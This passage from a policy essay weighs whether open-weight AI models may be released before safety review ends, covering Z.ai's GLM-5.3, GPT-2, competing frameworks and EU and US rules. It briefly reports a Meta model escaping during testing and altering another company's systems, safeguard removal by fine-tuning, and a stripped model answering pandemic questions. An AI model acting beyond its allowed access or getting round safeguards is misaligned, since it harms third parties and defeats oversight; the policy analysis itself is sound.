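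Z.ai also made the release harder to stop by announcing the date in advance. noze quotes its promise, "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". A company can break such a promise, as OpenAI did when it postponed gpt-oss shortly before the planned launch. But it has to explain the delay to customers and investors, which gives managers a reason to treat an unclear result as a pass. If no result could have changed the date, the hold gave some defenders a head start, but the review could not affect the release.

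A developer could instead announce the date on which it will decide. For example, it could say that it will publish the weights on August 28 if a modified copy does no better than existing open-weight models on a named set of hacking tasks. Otherwise, it would publish the results and keep hosting the model. Customers could still plan around the date, and outsiders could check whether the company kept to its condition.

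### Leaks and competing models

A leak can end the hosted stage early. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before even a two-week review would have finished. Developers can reduce this risk by letting partners use or fine-tune the model only on their own servers, but paying customers could still distill it.

Competitors can also make a delay pointless by publishing something similar. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates from Brown University had trained their own copy of the full-sized model from scratch and published it.

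Each stage of GPT-2's release was also less reversible than a hosted stage would have been, because OpenAI could withhold the next model size but couldn't take back the ones it had already released.

If a competitor publishes an equally capable model during the hold, the developer has less reason to keep waiting, because releasing its weights would then add little risk. That hadn't happened to Z.ai in August 2026. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws, so a longer hold could still have kept a new ability from the public while defenders prepared.

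## Should irreversibility forbid release before validation?

Nobody can recall published weights, but people disagree about whether that should stop a developer from publishing them before finishing a safety review. Much of the disagreement is about whether the developer should have to show that a model is safe enough to publish or the government should have to show that it is too dangerous. Two intermediate positions base the decision on how risky the model is, or on how much risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download.

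### Wait for the review

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, comes close to the strict view. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that Congress should require companies to assess and reduce their models' risks before release, whether or not they publish the weights. He also wants a ban on models that fail.

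One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet through a contractor's mistake during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense for that plan to exempt 1.2 from equally rigorous testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, although his company sells hosted models and competes with open-weight developers.

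The case for waiting is that a developer can't take back weights it published too early, but can still publish them next month if the wait proves unnecessary. With the invented numbers used earlier, a four-week wait was worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was above about 0.28%.

Critics reply that testing an open-weight model is pointless, because people can remove its safeguards in minutes and use a different model from the one the reviewers approved. They are right if reviewers test only the intact model, but reviewers can also remove the safeguards themselves and test what is left, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy's answer, that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models through distillation or fine-tuning, is weaker because a host can close the account of a customer who tries this.

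### Scale the rule to the risk

A single strict rule would treat very different models alike. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. They want developers to open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe, which leads to several levels of access:

| Level | Who gets what | Suitable for |
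|---|---|---|
| Open access | Anyone can download the weights | Most current models |
| Verified access | Approved researchers can download the weights | Models above a danger threshold that have clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | Researchers experiment with the model without getting the weights | Models whose weights are too risky to hand out |
| No wider access | Most of the world does without the model | Future models that may be too dangerous for any of the other levels |

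Özcan and colleagues compare verified access with medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to trusted researchers. This is risky for weights, because one leak makes them public for good. Suppose a developer approves 300 researchers, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights or having them stolen. The chance of at least one leak is then:

*1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%*

A sandbox avoids most of this risk, but someone has to pay for the computers and staff. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge this and think developers who believe in openness should be ready to pay.

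#### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI is more detailed. Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take extra measures | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
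| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line, for example in helping with biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release |

The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors could together cause more harm than society can withstand.

Tse and colleagues set the capability threshold lower for open weights than for hosted models. An open-weight developer has to allow for fine-tuning by skilled attackers, and can't rely on filters or block those attackers' access.

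Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers allow a hosted model to score up to 60% on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, because filters will block many dangerous requests. For an open-weight model, they might lower the limit by 10 points because fine-tuning could raise its score by that much, and by another 10 because the filters would be missing, which would make the limit 40%.

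The framework leaves developers a lot of discretion. It recommends a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It is also unclear whose ability to withstand harm counts. A model might be tolerable in a country with well-defended hospitals and banks but not in a poorer one, yet people in both can download it. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared countries.

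The zones don't remove the need to finish the review first, either. A developer can't know that a powerful model is green until it has tested a modified copy. If the model turns out to be red after release, Tse and colleagues can only recommend that hosting sites, cloud companies and others respond. The framework therefore comes close to the strict rule for the most capable models, but it lets developers of much weaker models use a simpler evaluation.

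### Judge by marginal risk

Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. Someone had removed the model's safeguards, and it answered. MacCarthy cites this to illustrate the danger, but the answer alone doesn't show that the model made an attack more likely. The answer might have been wrong, or no better than what a web search would find.

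Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for judging how much risk open weights add:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
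6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI as well. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a specific person and run the models on a phone.

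The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). It concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights at that time, but didn't rule out restrictions on future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act on it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus on judging the risks of openness by comparison with existing alternatives.

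#### What has changed since 2024

Kapoor and colleagues' February 2024 estimate of the added hacking risk from open-weight models is too out of date to rely on. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used these models to find software flaws automatically. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically. Since then, open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 have become able to write complete exploits, though this doesn't prove that the added risk is now high.

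Developers have been slow to produce better evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Developers followed all four of the practices the paper proposes for open weights with only one family, and followed none of them with most families.

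Even with good test results, the answer depends on what reviewers compare the model with. A new open-weight model may be weaker than the best hosted model but stronger than any model people can already download. Comparing it only with the hosted model would understate the added risk, because filters keep attackers from using everything a hosted model can do. But those filters sometimes fail, so ignoring hosted models would overstate the risk. Reviewers should compare the new model with what attackers can actually get from existing models, and they can estimate this by trying to get past the filters themselves.

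Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps aren't a complete method for deciding on a release. The steps don't include weighing benefits against risks, and they cover only known threats. The second limit matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because people may use the weights for years with tools that didn't exist when the reviewers made their comparison.

Marginal risk is a better reason to shorten a review than to release a model before the review is finished. If quick tests show that a model is clearly weaker than ones people can already download, further testing would add little. If the model might be stronger, its developer doesn't yet know the marginal risk and can't use it to justify the release.

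### Demand extraordinary evidence before blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software project Drupal, would make publication the default. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he proposes that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass deaths or comparable damage to society, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse.

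As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this level, though he thinks one eventually will.

Buytaert wants to regulate whoever can still prevent a harm. If a company builds an AI agent that can delete articles from its website, for example, the company decides whether the agent needs a person's approval and whether someone can restore a deleted article. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licenses, and a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer who later causes harm. He also worries that rules only the largest laboratories could satisfy would protect them from competition.

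This works well for accidents at ordinary companies but poorly against someone who downloads a model to attack others, because that person also decides what the agent may do. Buytaert himself calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, since the release may be the last moment anyone has meaningful control.

His standard also depends on someone producing the evidence. If developers rarely run the necessary tests, as Paskov and colleagues found, a government will rarely have clear proof of danger, and a developer could avoid being blocked by not testing. Buytaert does make developers responsible for testing, but his approach would be much safer if the law required them to finish before they publish. He would then disagree with supporters of the strict rule mainly about unclear results, since he would let the developer publish and they would make it wait.

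If several countries separately apply the requirement that a block must reduce the danger, each government could decide that blocking a release is useless because a developer in another country will publish something similar. All of them would then allow a release that they might have prevented by acting together.

Finally, limiting the test to catastrophes leaves out some of the harm with the best evidence. Fake sexual images would never justify blocking a model under Buytaert's test, although Kapoor and colleagues found that open weights add considerably to the problem. But they don't think governments can stop the underlying image models from spreading. They recommend acting against versions tailored for this purpose and against distribution of the images.

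### Could a strict rule work?

Taken literally, a ban on publishing weights before validation is complete would forbid every open release, because testers can never try everything a model might do. A workable rule has to define when the review is finished. It should specify the tests, how hard testers must try to remove the safeguards, what result counts as a failure, and who decides.

Researchers don't yet know how to set some of these. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) examines the EU principle that a legal requirement should be no more burdensome than its purpose demands. To apply this principle to AI tests, regulators would need to know how informative a test has to be, when a cheaper test is equally good, and how to make tests cheaper or less intrusive without losing information. The paper treats all three as open research problems.

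A legislature could still set a provisional endpoint for the review. It could, for example, give reviewers 30 days and a fixed budget to fine-tune a model for harm, then let the developer publish if the modified copy does no better than existing open-weight models on a named set of tasks. If the reviewers needed more time, they would have to explain why and set a new date. This would sometimes allow the release of a dangerous model, but the developer would know what it had to show, and reviewers couldn't delay a release indefinitely by requesting more tests.

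#### Small increases in risk

A model can pass such a review and still contribute to a growing danger, because small increases in risk add up over successive releases. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change, given the combined effect of past releases.

Regulators could instead compare every model released in a given year with the models available on January 1, and allow danger to rise by at most 20% in total. If each new model were 5% more dangerous than the last, the third would be about 15.8% more dangerous than the January models, so the first three developers could publish. The fourth would bring the total to 21.6%, so its developer would have to wait or make the model safer. Nobody can measure danger this precisely, and the fourth developer could fairly complain that the others had used up the allowance. But a fixed comparison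 would at least prevent the standard from loosening with every release.

#### Rivals who publish anyway

A rule in one country doesn't bind developers in another. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun control, and that a law can reduce access without ending it. He would require safety tests before any AI model, American or foreign, is sold in the United States, and would seek an agreement with China.

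Peng's objection is more convincing against a permanent ban than against a 30-day review, which delays a law-abiding developer by only a month. The rule should end the wait early if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. The regulator should check that the models are comparable, since both companies have reason to exaggerate how good theirs is.

#### Review by outsiders

Publishing a model's weights also helps people find flaws. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers, auditors and journalists can examine published weights, whereas hosts regularly retire their models, so researchers can't repeat earlier experiments. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can simulate attacks more realistically when they have the weights. A ban on publishing weights would stop much of this work, and some dangers might go unnoticed for longer.

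A developer can get part of the benefit before release by letting outside reviewers work with the weights on the developer's computers. But the developer chooses those reviewers, and a small group will miss things that thousands of researchers might find. Under a time-limited rule, the larger group can study the weights a few weeks later.

### Should a hosted model be available before the review is finished?

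A host can switch off its model, which makes an early release less risky. With the invented numbers used earlier, releasing before validation was narrowly the better choice. But some harms would still be permanent, such as those from a weapon design that a user has saved.

Companies could therefore order the tests by whether the harm is reversible. Before giving the public any access, they would finish the tests for help with weapons, for hacking and for dangerous actions by agents, and check that thieves can't easily copy the weights. Reviewers could study milder problems, such as flattery, poor advice or excessive refusals, while a limited number of people use the model. US bank supervisors accept a similar arrangement for models that a bank needs urgently.

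A weakness of this order is that reviewers have to know in advance which harms are permanent. Someone could make an irreversible decision on a flattering chatbot's advice, even though the flattery itself might seem easy to correct. Limiting the number of users makes such decisions less frequent but doesn't rule them out.

The harm in Meta's case happened during testing, so even a rule requiring developers to finish every test before release wouldn't have prevented it. Developers also have to keep a model away from other people's systems while they test what it can do.

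### What current rules require

| Rule | Before release | After release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that sign the code must finish a full assessment and find the risk acceptable | The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Included if the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day of release | Developers must report serious incidents, but the law has no procedure for ordering a recall | Included |
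| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California, from January 1, 2027 | Similar to California, with a shorter deadline for reporting | Included |
| US federal review | Voluntary, with few public details | No known recall procedure | Apparently excluded |

#### The European Union

The AI Act has extra requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. Developers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign.

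Signatories promise to fully assess a model before placing it on the market. They identify and analyze the risks and decide whether these are acceptable. If they aren't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again, and it may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is close to the strict view and makes no general exception for hosted models. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within limits. For the main risks, for example, it must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

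The code also lists withholding the weights at first as a possible safeguard, so a company could host a model and decide later whether to release its weights. The code uses marginal risk in one place, where it exempts a model from the security requirements if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download.

Before releasing a model, the company must write a safety report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. The EU's AI Office normally gets the report by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. For a hosted model, this delay does little damage because the company can still respond if the AI Office finds a mistake. With open weights, people could download the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees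 the full report.

The AI Office can test a released model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. Under Article 93, the AI Office can first discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where "necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, including recalls, a year after the duties took effect.

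#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has stricter rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed those risks and what they found.

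Under SB 53, a large developer could publish a worrying assessment and release the weights the same day, if its own plan allows this. If the developer breaks its plan, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports can warn the authorities, but SB 53 doesn't give them the power to take a model off the market.

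New York came closer to the strict view. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to make it more like California's law. The final version drops the ban and relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law.

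#### The US federal government

The Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026 but has released few details. MacCarthy reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. He also thinks the review is voluntary in name only, because the government could use export controls against a company that refuses to cooperate, as it did when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

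If MacCarthy is right about the exclusion, the government reviews only the models that developers can still withdraw. Export controls would not cover the others after publication, because US export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public.

### What a recall order could achieve

Suppose the European Commission asks a developer to recall an open-weight model that has been available for six months. The developer could withdraw the model, ask hosting sites and cloud companies to do the same, and warn the customers it knows about. Companies in the EU that run the model would have good reason to switch to another, especially if their lawyers or insurers saw the warning, but other users could keep sharing the weights directly with one another.

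Article 93 also applies only to the developer, which the law calls the provider. Someone who substantially changes a model can become the provider of a new one, according to Tse and colleagues, and the Commission might then need to make a separate request. People who only compress or lightly fine-tune the model would usually not become providers, so the Commission couldn't use Article 93 to make them delete their copies.

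MacCarthy thinks governments can do more by pressuring the large cloud companies and hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which most people depend on to find or run a model. This would make a banned model harder to get and much less attractive to ordinary businesses. The sites would still have to find altered copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that testing models for hidden dangers by fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power.

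The order would also affect honest users more than criminals. Suppose 80% of legitimate use, but only 10% of malicious use, goes through companies that a government can reach, and 95% of that use stops after the order. Then:

*legitimate use stopped = 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%*

*malicious use stopped = 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%*

A recall order can still make sense if the main danger is accidental, such as a model that gives hospitals bad advice, because most of the people at risk rely on users who will comply with the order. If the model is dangerous because it helps attackers, a recall could take it away from security teams while the attackers keep their copies. In that case, a government might do more good by telling defenders what the model can do and leaving them free to use it.
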